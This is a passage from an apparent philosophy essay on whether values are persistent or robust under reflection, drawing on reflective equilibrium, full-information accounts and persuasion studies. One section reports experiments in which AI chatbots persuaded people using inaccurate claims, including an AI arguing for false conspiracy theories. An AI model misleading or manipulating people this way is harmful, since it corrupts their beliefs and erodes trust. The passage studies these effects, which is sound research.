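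Other philosophers imagine a more drastic improvement. In "Moral Realism" (1986), Peter Railton describes Lonnie, a traveler in a foreign country who feels miserable and wants a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, and milk would make him worse. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, a version of him who has full and vivid knowledge of his body, circumstances and history, and who makes no mistakes about how to get what he wants. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want clear liquids. Railton asks what the informed self would want the ordinary self to want because the two may need different things. For example, Lonnie might need a medical textbook that Lonnie-Plus has no use for.

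David Lewis, in "Dispositional Theories of Value" (1989), relies on imagination more than on complete factual knowledge. On his account, something is a value if we would be disposed to value it under the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with it, and to value something is to want to want it. A smoker who craves a cigarette but wishes the craving would go away desires the cigarette without valuing it.

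These tests could treat Bob differently. Rawls would have him bring his two sentences into line with each other and with a principle. Brandt would have him picture the facts about theft and prison, and his severity may fade if it comes from an old association between homelessness and violence. But Brandt's procedure doesn't require him to make his sentences consistent. Lewis would have him imagine, as fully as he can, what ten years in a cell is like.

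None of these philosophers thinks the passage of time is enough to idealize a preference. If a judgment survives a month that brings no new information, arguments or experiences, it has been shown to be stable only in their absence. Rawls's 1951 stability condition comes closest to a test of persistence, but it requires the judges to be competent each time they judge. Brandt's procedure takes weeks or months because repeated exposure to relevant information needs time to take effect.

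### A formal model of reflective equilibrium

Descriptions of reflective equilibrium tend to be vague about how a person moves back and forth between judgments and principles. In *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021) turned the process into rules that a computer can follow. The topic is a fixed pool of sentences and their negations, with fixed logical links between them. The agent has *commitments*, the sentences it currently accepts, and a *theory*, a consistent set of sentences that serve as principles. The commitments may contain hidden contradictions, but never both a sentence and its negation.

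The agent has three aims. *Account* is the fit between theory and commitments. It falls when the theory contradicts a commitment, fails to imply one, or implies something the agent does not accept. *Systematicity* is higher when a few principles imply many sentences. *Faithfulness* falls when the agent drops or denies commitments it started with, but adding new ones costs nothing. A weighted sum combines the three into a single score:

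$$Z = \alpha_A \cdot \text{account} + \alpha_S \cdot \text{systematicity} + \alpha_F \cdot \text{faithfulness},$$

where the weights add up to 1. In their worked examples, Beisbart and colleagues set them at 0.35, 0.55 and 0.10.

The agent then alternates between picking the theory that scores highest given its current commitments and picking the commitments that score highest given that theory. It continues until it reaches a *fixed point*, where neither step changes anything. The process must end because no step lowers the score and there are only finitely many combinations of theory and commitments.

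In one of their examples, with the sentences relabeled, principle $P$ implies $a$, $b$ and $c$ and rules out $d$. Principle $Q$ implies $c$, $d$ and $e$ and rules out $b$. The agent starts out accepting $a$, $b$, $c$, $d$ and $e$ and has no view about $P$ or $Q$.

1. The agent adopts the theory $\{Q, a\}$, which implies four of its five commitments.
2. It brings its commitments into line with the theory, so it now accepts $Q$ and rejects $b$ and $P$.
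3. It drops $a$ from the theory, because a theory with one principle is more systematic.
4. It drops $a$ from its commitments, because the theory no longer implies it.

After that, neither move changes anything. The agent ends up accepting $Q$, $c$, $d$ and $e$, rejecting $b$ and $P$, and having no view about $a$.

But the theory $\{P, e\}$ would have scored just as well on the first move, and the agent chose between the two theories at random. The example has a second, equally good end state, organized around $P$, in which the agent accepts $a$, $b$ and $c$ and rejects $d$. The same starting judgments can therefore lead to opposite conclusions about $b$ and $d$. Only $c$ remains from the agent's five initial sentences in both end states.

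The weight on faithfulness gives the agent credit for keeping a commitment just because it held that commitment at the start. A very high weight makes reflection conservative, and a weight of zero lets the agent abandon all its initial commitments for a neat theory. Critics have complained that reflective equilibrium is too conservative. Beisbart and colleagues reply that this depends on the weights, which most writers on the subject have never specified.

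### How often the process reaches full equilibrium

A fixed point can fall short of equilibrium in two ways. First, it may not be a *global optimum*, a combination of theory and commitments with the highest possible score. The agent changes its theory and its commitments separately, so it can miss an improvement that requires changing both at once. Similarly, a hiker on a diagonal ridge who can step only north, south, east or west may find that every permitted step leads downhill, even though the ridge continues to rise.

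Second, even a global optimum can leave some commitments unexplained, because the agent may have accepted a less complete account of them for the sake of simplicity or faithfulness. Beisbart and colleagues reserve the term *full equilibrium state* for a global optimum whose theory implies all of the agent's commitments and nothing else.

Their first results were encouraging. They ran the process from 500 random starting points, using the logical links and weights from their examples. The agent reached a global optimum in 95% of runs, and 75% of those runs, or about 71% of all runs, ended in full equilibrium states. When they kept the original starting points and varied the weights, the share was about 57%.

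In *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, Freivogel and Cacean (2024) tested the model much more widely. They generated the logical links at random, tried many combinations of weights, and used pools of six to nine sentences plus their negations. They also compared four variants of the model. Some replace the original quadratic scoring with a simpler linear version. In two, the agent searches only locally, changing its attitude to one sentence at a time instead of comparing every possible replacement as the original agent does.

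| Variant | Fixed points that are global optima | Fixed points that are full equilibrium states |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic, full search (as in 2021) | 76% | 9.3% |
| Linear, full search | 73% | 23.5% |
| Quadratic, local search | 33% | 5.2% |
| Linear, local search | 45% | 19.8% |

In the original model, fewer than one fixed point in ten was a full equilibrium. These figures count each distinct fixed point once. Counting every path the agent could take through the ties raises the figure for the linear model with local search to 47.9% and changes the others by at most three percentage points.

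The weights explain only part of the gap between 71% and 9.3%. At the two tested settings closest to the 2021 weights, the original model reached full equilibrium at 15% and 31% of its fixed points. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from the logical links. In the 2021 examples, two principles neatly divide the topic between them, and random links seldom produce such a division.

Even the best available position usually left some judgments without support from the theory, and this was a bigger obstacle to full equilibrium than poor search. Three quarters of the original model's fixed points were global optima, but only 11.5% of all global optima under the quadratic scoring were full equilibrium states. Freivogel and Cacean do not regard this as a clear defect, since forcing every judgment into a system may be undesirable. A person can reasonably keep a judgment that no principle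 they know explains.

Their results on consistency are harder to excuse. When the agent's initial commitments contained a hidden contradiction, 54% of the original model's fixed points (positions that no further adjustment would improve) still contained one. So if someone has stopped changing their mind after reflection, that is only weak evidence that their judgments are consistent.

These are small artificial problems, and the percentages should not be read as estimates for human beings. Freivogel and Cacean point out that one reconstruction of the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson's paper on the trolley problem uses 25 sentences. With that many sentences, an agent that searched every option would have to compare about 850 billion sets of commitments at each step. The simulations do show that a stopping point and an equilibrium are different, even for an agent that never gets tired or angry.

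### Does the order of arguments matter?

If a person engages first with $r_1$ and then with $r_2$, they end up with $F(F(J, r_1), r_2)$, which need not equal $F(F(J, r_2), r_1)$. Suppose two students consider the same argument and the same dilemma in opposite orders. The first student reads a strong argument that intuitions about unusual cases are unreliable, then considers the surgeon's dilemma, and may dismiss the feeling that the surgeon must not kill the patient. The second student considers the dilemma first, feels sure that killing the patient would be wrong, and later concludes that the argument has a flaw somewhere.

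A contributor to the online discussion *A couple of quick points about "reflective equilibrium"* suggests replacing "reflective equilibrium" with "the possibly null set of eventual reflective equilibria". The set could be empty because a person who keeps going back over old arguments might never settle. In the formal model, several end points are common even when the order of arguments doesn't vary. Freivogel and Cacean found more than one global optimum in 58% of their setups.

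Letting people return to earlier inputs after they have seen the later ones should help when the order mattered only because they had forgotten an argument or were still swayed by a vivid story. It will not help the two students much, because the input each saw first changed the standard they use to judge the second.

A stricter remedy is to count a judgment as robust only if it survives every order of the arguments, as $c$ survives both outcomes in the example above. Nobody could check every order directly even for ten arguments, which have 3,628,800 possible orders. The judgments that survive may also be few and rather general. Still, this remedy seems right for anyone who wants to attribute a value to a person, because it avoids crediting that person with a view they hold only because of which book they read first.

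One could instead accept that a person has several possible equilibria and is justified in holding any of them. This is a reasonable position about justification, but it is less satisfactory for someone who has to act on another person's values, since the equilibria may recommend opposite actions. The same problem arises between people. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) simulated communities in which every agent reaches an equilibrium, and found that the agents tended to reach different ones.

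### Can one person take in all the information?

David Sobel raised a problem for full-information accounts in "Full Information Accounts of Well-Being" (1994). He argued that knowing about a way of life includes knowing what it is like to live it, and that one person may be unable to know this about many different lives at once. For example, part of what it is like to grow up in an isolated religious community may be having no idea what life outside is like. Someone who already knows a dozen other lives cannot experience the community that way.

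Sobel considered whether the idealized person could sample the lives one after another. But each life would affect how the person experiences the next, so the problem of order returns. If the person instead forgets each life before starting another and recovers all the memories at the end, they must compare those memories from a single point of view. It is unclear why remembering a life from that point of view would preserve what it was like to live it.

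Connie Rosati argues in "Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good" (1995) that how a fact strikes someone depends on their temperament, interests and abilities. A shy person and a gregarious one can both know everything about life in a large family and respond to it in opposite ways. An idealized person would need incompatible traits to appreciate every life as the people who live it do. And if we changed someone enough to make them capable of this, the original person might have no reason to accept the changed person's preferences as advice.

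These arguments seem to me to succeed against *full* information, meaning complete acquaintance with every possible life. They are much weaker against the idea of better information. Lonnie does not have to experience a thousand other lives to find out that milk will make him ill. A person choosing between two careers can talk to people in both, try each for a summer and compare. The comparison will be imperfect, but it will usually improve on a guess. However, this reply leaves no natural place to stop. "All the information" at least sounds like a definite set, but someone who settles for "more information" has to decide which information, and how much.

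### Why these improvements and not others?

David Enoch asked in "Why Idealize?" (2005) what justifies the choice of ideal conditions. We have good reason to read a clock in daylight, because there is a fact about what time it is and people read clocks more accurately in good light. A philosopher who thinks values exist independently of what people want can likewise defend calm, well-informed reflection as a means of getting values right. But many defenders of idealized preferences think that these preferences *make* things valuable, which leaves no independent fact for reflection to get right. Enoch suspected that they add the ideal conditions only to avoid embarrassing results, such as having to say that a harmful pill is good for a patient who wants it.

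The best reply is that the patient's preference is for a pill that will help, and the real pill will not. Correcting the mistake shows us the patient's attitude to the actual pill, and we can see the point of doing this without appealing to an independent fact about value. This is a good reason to include facts about the options in $R$. It gives less support to Brandt's repeated exposures or to the demand that all of a person's judgments fit together. Bob may know exactly what both thefts and both sentences involve and still give inconsistent answers.

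Another reply is that people want their judgments improved. Bob would be horrified by the equation that predicts his sentences, so in asking him to reconsider we apply a standard he already accepts. This reply works well for Bob, but not for people who have no such wish. It also leads to a regress. If Bob's first opinions about theft are unreliable, his first opinion about how to improve them might be too. We could ask what he would think of the procedure after reflection, but that reflection would need its own procedure. At some point a person has to rely on a standard they have not tested, and the most they can do is leave it open to later criticism.

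The difficulty becomes practical when different procedures give different answers. Suppose Bob spends a month listening to victims of theft describe what they lost, and an otherwise identical Bob spends it visiting people serving long sentences. Each then studies the other's material. Both have received accurate, vivid and relevant information, but one may now favor longer sentences and the other shorter ones. Alex Horne (2022), in *Too many cooks*, argues that idealization generally produces too many ideal selves to give a person determinate advice. In this case, asking what the ideal Bob would want may not settle what Bob values, because at least two ideal Bobs disagree.

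One way to limit the divergence is to improve a person's judgment in small steps and ask for their approval before each one. The process is then less likely to end with preferences that are completely alien to the person who began it. This doesn't ensure a single result, since Bob might reasonably have approved either month. A long series of approved steps can also lead to preferences that he would have rejected at the outset.

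### What partial robustness can establish

If nobody can consider every argument in every order under every defensible procedure, nobody can show that a judgment is unconditionally robust. One can still report that someone kept a judgment after engaging with a particular set of inputs presented in a particular way. Rawls claimed about this much when he compared his theory with a few rivals.

If a judgment is robust over a set of inputs, it is also robust over every smaller set inside it, so adding inputs can only reduce the number of robust judgments. One failure therefore shows that a judgment is not robust over any set containing that input, while a hundred successes leave open whether it will survive the next input. A failure counts only if the person was judging competently. If a smooth talker confuses Bob into shortening a sentence, that does not count against the sentence.

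The choice of inputs therefore matters more than their number. Comparing Bob's two cases tests his sentences better than reading a long file on either theft, because the comparison addresses the most likely mistake. The best input for someone who judges on impulse might be a vivid description of the consequences, while for the patient it is one sentence about a drug interaction. A tester who wants informative results should look for the inputs most likely to change the person's mind, and report them.

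The rival procedures sometimes agree. The patient would withdraw the request for the pill whether they consulted their other judgments, pictured the facts as Brandt recommends, or took the advice of a fully informed self. Lonnie would likewise give up the milk. In such cases we can say what the person would want on reflection without deciding which philosopher is right. But the two Bobs, who each spent a month with a different group, one with victims and the other with prisoners, reach different views of sentencing. Until there is some reason to prefer one month to the other, we can say only that Bob's view depends on which group he spends the month with.

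## Cases in which the two tests give different answers

Persistence and robustness often go together, but a judgment can have either property without the other.

Suppose the staff of an office vote every December on whether its annual donation goes to a donkey sanctuary or to a charity that hands out mosquito nets. Four colleagues vote this year and next year. The organizer then gives each of them both charities' accounts and the best arguments on each side, and they vote a third time.

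| | First vote | A year later | After the accounts and arguments | Persistent? | Robust? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | nets | nets | nets | yes | yes |
| Tom | sanctuary | sanctuary | nets | yes | no |
| Priya | nets | sanctuary | nets | no | yes |
| Leo | sanctuary | nets | whichever side he read last | no | no |

Ruth studied the accounts before the first vote, remembers them well and has an answer to each objection. Tom votes for the sanctuary because the office always has, and he switches when he learns that the sanctuary has enough money in the bank to cover eight years of running costs. Leo has no real view and picks the leaflet on top of the pile.

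Priya's case is unusual. She also studied the accounts before the first vote, and while she remembered the figures, no argument or photograph could change her preference for the nets. A year later she has forgotten the figures, and a picture of a donkey changes her mind. When she rereads the accounts, she chooses the nets again, as she does every time she works through the question.

Tom's judgment satisfies $J(t+d) = J(t)$ because nothing in $R$ reached him during the year, but $F(J, r) \neq J$ when $r$ is the sanctuary's accounts. Priya's first vote satisfies $F(J, r) = J$ for every $r$ in $R$, but $J(t+d) \neq J(t)$ because she forgot an input, and $R$ contains only inputs, not the loss of them. So neither persistence nor stability under reflection entails the other.

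Robustness would guarantee persistence for someone who forgot nothing, made no slips, and spent the year encountering only members of $R$ and engaging with them competently. Persistence would establish robustness over $R$ if the person engaged competently with every member of $R$ during the year and never wavered. Most people's years fall between these extremes. An unchanged vote is stronger evidence of robustness the more of $R$ the person has dealt with between the two votes, and Tom had dealt with none of it.

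### Two coins with the same estimate

Coins show the same contrast with exact numbers. Suppose someone has tossed one coin 1,000 times and seen 500 heads, and knows nothing at all about a second coin. For each coin they start from a *uniform prior*, which means that before any tosses they treat every possible bias, from never landing heads to always landing heads, as equally likely. After $h$ heads and $t$ tails, the probability of heads on the next toss is then

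$$P(\text{heads}) = \frac{h+1}{h+t+2}.$$

This gives 501/1,002 for the first coin and 1/2 for the second, so both estimates are exactly 0.5. If the coins sit in a drawer for years, the estimates will stay at 0.5.

Now suppose each coin lands heads ten times in a row. The first estimate rises to 511/1,012, or about 0.505, and the second rises to 11/12, or about 0.92. It would take 5,010 heads in a row to raise the first estimate to 11/12.

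The philosopher Brian Skyrms (1977), in *Resiliency, propensities, and causal necessity*, called this kind of stability *resiliency*. Let $A$ be an event and let $\mathcal{B}$ be a set of possible further facts, including combinations of them, each compatible both with $A$ and with its opposite. The resiliency of the probability of $A$ is

$$1 - \max_{B \in \mathcal{B}} \left| P(A) - P(A \mid B) \right|.$$

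A value of 1 means that nothing in $\mathcal{B}$ would change the probability. Suppose $A$ is heads on the eleventh toss from now and $\mathcal{B}$ covers the possible results of the ten tosses before it. Ten heads or ten tails would change the probability most, so the first estimate has a resiliency of about 0.995 and the second about 0.58. If $\mathcal{B}$ covers a hundred tosses, the figures fall to about 0.95 and 0.51. Resiliency is therefore relative to a set of facts, just as robustness is relative to $R$.

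Because the formula uses the largest shift, adding irrelevant facts to $\mathcal{B}$ doesn't raise the score, whereas it would if the score were the share of inputs that the preference survives.

Skyrms applied the idea to the chances in scientific laws, which should stay stable when experimenters vary the circumstances. The EA Forum encyclopedia entry *credal resilience* applies it to people's degrees of belief and adds that new information is usually worth more to someone whose estimate has low resilience. For example, a person about to bet on the second coin should toss it a few times first, but ten more tosses of the first coin would hardly be worth the trouble.

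However, an estimate can have high resiliency for a bad reason. Someone who has never tossed the second coin but has decided that it must be perfectly fair will still say 0.5 after ten heads. Their estimate has a resiliency of 1, higher than that of the person who tossed the first coin a thousand times.

### Beliefs that people had never heard questioned

In 1961 the psychologists William McGuire and Demetrios Papageorgis looked for real beliefs that resemble the second coin, and used *cultural truisms*, beliefs so widely shared that people have seldom heard anyone attack them. McGuire followed this up with 168 students at the University of Illinois in *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs* (1961). He suspected that people stay confident in their beliefs largely by avoiding counterarguments, and he compared such people to someone raised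 in a germ-free environment, who is healthy until the first infection.

The four truisms were that everyone should brush their teeth after every meal if possible, see a doctor once a year, and get a yearly chest X-ray, and that penicillin has almost always benefited mankind. Students thought they were taking a test of analytic thinking. They read messages of about 600 words, underlined the crucial clause in each paragraph, and later rated their beliefs on a 15-point scale. Some messages attacked a truism, for example with the claim that yearly check-ups would swamp medical facilities and hinder specialization. Before the attack, some students read arguments supporting the truism, some read counterarguments and their refutations, and some read both.

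| What students read first | No attack | Attack using counterarguments already refuted | Attack using new counterarguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.44 | – | 9.94 |
| Supporting arguments | 13.48 | – | 10.54 |
| Refuted counterarguments | 11.30 | 12.16 | 9.96 |
| Both | 12.62 | 11.51 | 11.25 |

A single message that took five minutes to read lowered the average belief of unprepared students by 2.5 points. Supporting arguments produced the strongest beliefs before an attack, but afterward those beliefs were only slightly stronger than the unprepared students' beliefs. Students who had read refutations started with the weakest beliefs but kept them best when the attack used the same counterarguments. Refutations alone gave no protection against new counterarguments. The strength of these beliefs before the attack was a poor predictor of how well they would withstand it.

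These figures are weaker evidence about robustness than they look. The average after an attack was still above 8, the midpoint of the scale, so most students probably still agreed with the truisms, but less strongly. The attacks were also propaganda. McGuire told the students afterwards that he had prepared the messages without necessarily taking account of the evidence, and losing confidence in a belief because of dubious facts is not the same as rejecting it after competent reflection. But better information can also undermine truisms. Doctors no longer recommend a yearly chest X-ray for everyone, so a well-informed student today would give up at least one of the four.

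McGuire also measured each belief in a single two-hour session, so we can only infer that the truisms had persisted. The inference is safe, because people widely accepted the truisms and rarely challenged them.

Haugtvedt, Schumann and colleagues (1994), in *Advertising Repetition and Variation Strategies*, measured both the persistence and the resistance of attitudes formed when people see an ad repeatedly, with variations each time. In their first experiment, different ways of varying the ad produced equally positive attitudes to the product, although those attitudes were based on quite different things. In the second, the attitudes were equally extreme, lasted equally well, and were held with equal confidence, but when a later message attacked the product, the attitudes produced by one strategy resisted better than those produced by the other.

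*Predicting the Effectiveness of Different Strategies of Advertising Variation*, an earlier paper that Schumann also worked on, draws a distinction that suggests how this can happen. A *cosmetic* variation changes features of the ad that have nothing to do with the product's merits, while a *substantive* one presents different attributes of the product. One person might see the same pen against five pretty backgrounds, while another reads about its ink, grip, refills, weight and price. A week later, both may like the pen equally well and feel equally sure about it. If a rival then claims that the ink smudges, the first person has only a pleasant memory of the pen, while the second still has four other reasons to like it.

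The result shows that persistence can't be rescued as a test simply by also requiring that the person be confident in the attitude. Here the attitudes were equally lasting and held with equal confidence, yet they differed under attack, just as the two coins share an estimate of 0.5 until somebody tosses them. However, resisting a rival's ad is much less demanding than surviving reflection, and people may hold on to an opinion about a pen for reasons that would not carry over to a moral question.

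### How long persuasion by AI lasts

Priya's pattern is harder to find in experiments. A researcher would have to record what people conclude after thinking a question through, what they say once the reasons have faded from memory, and what they conclude when they think it through again. Several studies of persuasion by AI chatbots provide rough versions of the first two measurements, because researchers questioned participants again weeks or months after a conversation full of arguments.

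*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) has the longest follow-up. People in the UK rated their agreement with a policy, then discussed it by text with an AI or a human trying to persuade them. The humans included world-champion debaters and professional canvassers, and the AI beat every group of them. The evidence suggests it did so mainly by making more factual claims, about 37 per conversation. Five to ten months after their conversations, 2,782 people rated the policies again.

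In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans talk to a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election, and surveyed them again over a month later. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) covers a wider range of models and prompts, with a follow-up after one month.

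| Study | Delay | Effect remaining |
|---|---|---|
| *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Lin and colleagues, candidate preference | more than 1 month | about 34% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, AI on policy | 5–10 months | 14% (from 12.9 points to 1.9) |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, humans on policy | 5–10 months | 5% (from 7.3 points to 0.4, not distinguishable from zero) |
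| Hackenburg and colleagues, donations to charity | about 4.5 months | none detectable |

The 34% is Lin and colleagues' estimate of how much of each person's change of opinion right after the conversation remained at the follow-up. People who had moved ten points were, on average, about 3.4 points from their starting view a month later. If everyone who skipped the follow-up had returned to their starting view, the figure would be 25%. A direct comparison of the people who had talked to the two chatbots gave 26%, but this estimate was too uncertain to rule out zero.

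Opinions seem to slip back quickly at first and then more slowly. If people lost two thirds of the effect every month, almost none would remain after ten months, but Hackenburg and colleagues still found a seventh of it. The exact shape of the decline is uncertain because the comparison is across different countries and topics, and the ten-month estimate is imprecise (the remaining effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 3.3 points).

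An average also doesn't show how the remaining change is distributed. If a seventh of the effect remains, everyone may have kept a seventh of their change, or one person in seven may have kept all of it while the others went back to their old view. In the second case, the people who kept their new opinion might remember their reasons, as Ruth does, or might only have got used to the new answer.

### Whether people slid back because they forgot the reasons

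Most of the people these chatbots persuaded ended up close to where they started. Some of them may be like Priya, who would return to the same conclusion if she saw the arguments again. Others may have gone along with a fluent and insistent chatbot and gone back to their earlier views once it stopped. The two groups' ratings match before the conversation, after it and months later. Showing people the arguments again at the follow-up would help tell the two groups apart, but neither Hackenburg and colleagues nor Lin and colleagues report doing so.

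Lin and colleagues checked whether memory mattered. At the follow-up, they asked people what they remembered of the conversation and used an AI model to separate those who recalled something from those who recalled nothing. If people return toward their old opinions because they forget the conversation, those who remember it should keep more of their new opinion. The estimate is consistent with this, as people who recalled something kept about 17 percentage points more of their initial change in candidate preference. But the uncertainty runs from 5 points less to 40 points more, so the data fit either a large effect of memory or none. The measure is also crude, because someone who remembered only that the chatbot was polite would be classed as recalling something.

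Other studies suggest that reasons matter during a conversation but that people don't always remember them afterward. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) describes earlier work in which a chatbot produced a large and lasting drop in belief in conspiracy theories by offering evidence against them. When the researchers told the chatbot to persuade without such evidence, the effect disappeared. The 2025 study followed 67 people for a month to see whether conversations with an AI would teach them to spot false news by themselves. The conversations reduced belief in misinformation but did not produce a lasting improvement in people's ability to spot it on their own.

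The closest match to Priya's case in this research is only indirect. People judged better when an AI supplied reasons than they later did alone, but the later test covered their skills on new material, not the judgments they had already made. The AI may also have done most of the thinking, whereas Priya works through the accounts herself, which is why her repeated conclusion can count as hers.

*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) reports a similar result for theories that arise right after a dramatic event. In one of its experiments, talking people out of a theory about one shooting did not make them less inclined to believe in a conspiracy behind a later mass shooting. At the follow-up, their belief in other popular conspiracy theories was 3.3 points lower, which was barely significant. After a correction for which participants returned,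 it was 2.3 points lower, which was not significant. People who had absorbed a general reason for doubt would probably have applied it more widely, although a good argument about one shooting need not apply to another.

So there is little direct evidence for robust but impermanent judgments. The pattern is still plausible, since anyone who has had to work out the same puzzle twice has experienced it. Finding out how common it is among judgments about values would require the missing third measurement.

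### Whether true and false arguments last equally long

If durability were a sign of good reasons, opinions formed from accurate information should outlast opinions formed from falsehoods. An experiment could test this by persuading some people with accurate claims and others with inaccurate ones, then measuring their opinions again after a month or more. The long follow-ups do not report durability separately for accurate and inaccurate claims, so they cannot settle the question, but they do provide some clues.

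In the conversations Hackenburg and colleagues studied, accurate and inaccurate claims initially went with about equally large changes of opinion, and people could barely tell when a persuader was making things up. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* likewise found no sign that inaccurate claims added to persuasion after accounting for the total number of claims. Since people did not sort the claims by accuracy when they heard them, it would be a little surprising if they did so months later without help, unless the false claims conflicted with something they read in the meantime.

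Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the AI's long, rapid messages may have left people less opportunity to think critically than the humans' shorter ones did. Psychologists generally expect opinions to fade faster when people have not examined them closely. The AI's effects should then have faded faster than the humans', but they lasted at least as well. Either people thought about the AI's messages more than one would guess from their pace, or close examination does less to make opinions last than psychologists expect.

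The election study comes closer to comparing accurate and inaccurate persuasion. Lin and colleagues ran similar experiments in the United States, Canada and Poland, and Nature Asia (2025) reports that the chatbots supporting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries. But the 34% figure comes only from the American experiment and pools people who talked to either chatbot. Separate persistence estimates for each chatbot would be more useful, although they would still compare two political groups as well as two levels of accuracy.

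*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) offers a clearer contrast, over a shorter delay. One chatbot argued for deontological ethics, which judges actions by duties and rules, and another for utilitarian ethics, which judges them by their consequences. Each moved people toward the principle it argued for. Two weeks later, the shift toward deontology had shrunk but not disappeared, while the shift toward utilitarianism had not declined significantly. The paper takes this to mean that persistence varies with the type of principle, and that people had internalized the arguments rather than just going along with the chatbot.

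Neither inference is very secure. Each group had only about 60 people, and both shifts seem to have declined somewhat. One decline was statistically significant and the other was not, but that is poor evidence that the two declines differ. A lasting shift is also weak evidence that people internalized the arguments, since people can keep an opinion long after forgetting the argument for it. The two chatbots shifted the opinions of similar people in opposite directions, and both shifts lasted, so persistence can't show which group, if either, had moved closer to what it would accept on full reflection.

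In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested whether changed beliefs survived a challenge, whereas the other studies tested whether they survived a delay. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an AI argued either for it or against it. Nearly all of the theories were false. In the first experiment, belief rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against, so false and true conclusions were about equally easy to promote. Participants who had heard the case for the theory then learned that the AI had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. Their belief dropped by 19.2 points, to below its starting level. One participant's confidence that the government controls people's behavior with chemicals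 sprayed from aircraft rose from 49% to 99% after the first conversation and fell to 10% after the second.

In a later experiment, Costello and colleagues also gave corrections to people who had heard the case *against* their theory, and their belief in it remained lower. A few minutes of correction distinguished two changes of opinion that had looked equally strong. The test was not entirely fair, because an AI arguing against a false theory has less need to make things up, so there is usually less to correct. A stricter version would show both groups the best available case against their new opinion.

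The same corrections prevent the study from showing how long the false beliefs would have lasted. Researchers could not ethically leave people believing in a conspiracy for a month when an AI had invented the evidence for it. They could perhaps use harmless falsehoods instead, such as a made-up history of the umbrella, and compare how long people believe them with how long people believe equally surprising true stories.

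## When a judgment survives reflection only because it is entrenched

The corrections in that experiment worked because people could still let go of beliefs that an AI had only just given them. Someone who can't let go of a belief or desire will keep it however good the challenge to it is. On Richard Brandt's test, a desire is rational if it would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts. He noticed that some desires would survive any such exposure "since they have been so firmly learned at an early age", and he counted them as rational too.

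The argument can be set out in five steps:

1. A desire is rational if it would survive the exposure, and irrational if it would not.
2. Some desires would survive only because a person learned them early and firmly.
3. Those desires are therefore rational.
4. How early and firmly someone learned to want a thing has no bearing on whether the thing is worth wanting.
5. A desire can therefore be rational for a reason that has no bearing on whether its object is worth wanting.

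Brandt accepted the first three steps, and the fourth is hard to deny. Anyone who wants to avoid the conclusion has to change the definition in step 1.

In *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, James Sennett gives the examples of a compulsive eater who knows exactly how dangerous the habit is and an alcoholic who goes on drinking after losing his family, job and friends. Under Brandt's definition, their cravings are rational if no information would weaken them. A defender of Brandt might reply that neither person fully appreciates the facts, but Sennett points out that this is circular if the only evidence for it is that the craving persists.

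The philosopher Adrian Piper argues in *Brandt's Instrumentalism* that Brandt's test can be read in two ways. A desire might qualify because it survives, "for whatever reason", or it might survive because the person recognizes that it is rational. She finds the same ambiguity in John Stuart Mill's claim that people who know two pleasures well will choose the higher one. Their choice could make that pleasure higher, or their experience could let them recognize that it already was. She thinks Mill meant recognition, while Brandt required only that the desire survive.

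Piper also argues that Brandt's way of deciding which facts are relevant is circular. Brandt treats information as relevant to a desire if it would affect that desire, so fewer facts count against a more rigid desire. Suppose a drinker wants oblivion and reads in a medical journal what alcohol does to the liver. If the article doesn't change the desire, it is irrelevant by this standard, even if everyone else thinks it pertinent.

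### Why Brandt accepted the result

Brandt wanted a test that did not depend on anyone's values. He banned praise and moral language because either could let the tester's opinions influence the result. If he had added that a desire must survive *because its object is good*, the tester would have needed to know what is good before starting. A tester who thought chess was a waste of time could then have rejected any desire to play it.

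His verdict is also milder than it sounds. When he called a desire rational, he meant only that having it is not irrational, and people who lack it are not making a mistake. This fits many desires that people learn early. Someone who grew up on the coast may always want to live near the sea, whatever they read about damp and flooding, and it would be odd to call that desire irrational.

Norman Daniels suggested using stronger techniques than Brandt's on desires that are clearly mistaken. That might help the alcoholic, but somebody would have to decide which desires those are, and Brandt had designed his procedure to avoid that decision.

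Sennett proposes a third category instead. Reflection would weaken irrational desires and create or strengthen rational ones, while desires it did not affect would be *non-rational*. The wish to live by the sea and the craving for drink would both be non-rational, which seems fair as far as information alone can settle the matter. But the category would also include some of the best-supported preferences. Ruth, the colleague who had studied both charities' accounts before her first vote, already prefers the mosquito nets as strongly as the evidence warrants, so more reflection would not change her preference, and it would count as non-rational.

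### Inertia and entrenchment

Tom's first two votes for the donkey sanctuary showed inertia, which can pass a test of time but fails the first good challenge. Entrenchment is harder to detect because it can pass both.

Suppose a fifth colleague, Hugo, went to a school that collected money for mosquito nets every winter. He votes for the nets this year and next year, then reads the accounts and the arguments carefully and votes for the nets again. His record is identical to Ruth's, but he would have voted for the nets whatever the accounts contained.

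Probability theory shows why his third vote is worth less than hers. Let $M$ mean that the full case favors the nets, and let $S$ mean that a vote for the nets survives the reading. Then

$$P(M \mid S) = \frac{P(S \mid M)\,P(M)}{P(S \mid M)\,P(M) + P(S \mid \text{not } M)\,P(\text{not } M)}.$$

Suppose the organizer starts with a 50% probability that the full case favors the nets, and that Ruth would keep her vote 90% of the time if it does and 20% of the time if it doesn't. Her unchanged vote then raises the probability to 0.45/0.55, or about 82%. Hugo would keep his vote in either case, so both conditional probabilities are 1 and the organizer stays at 50%. His vote might still be right, but its survival is no evidence of that.

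### How people avoid challenges

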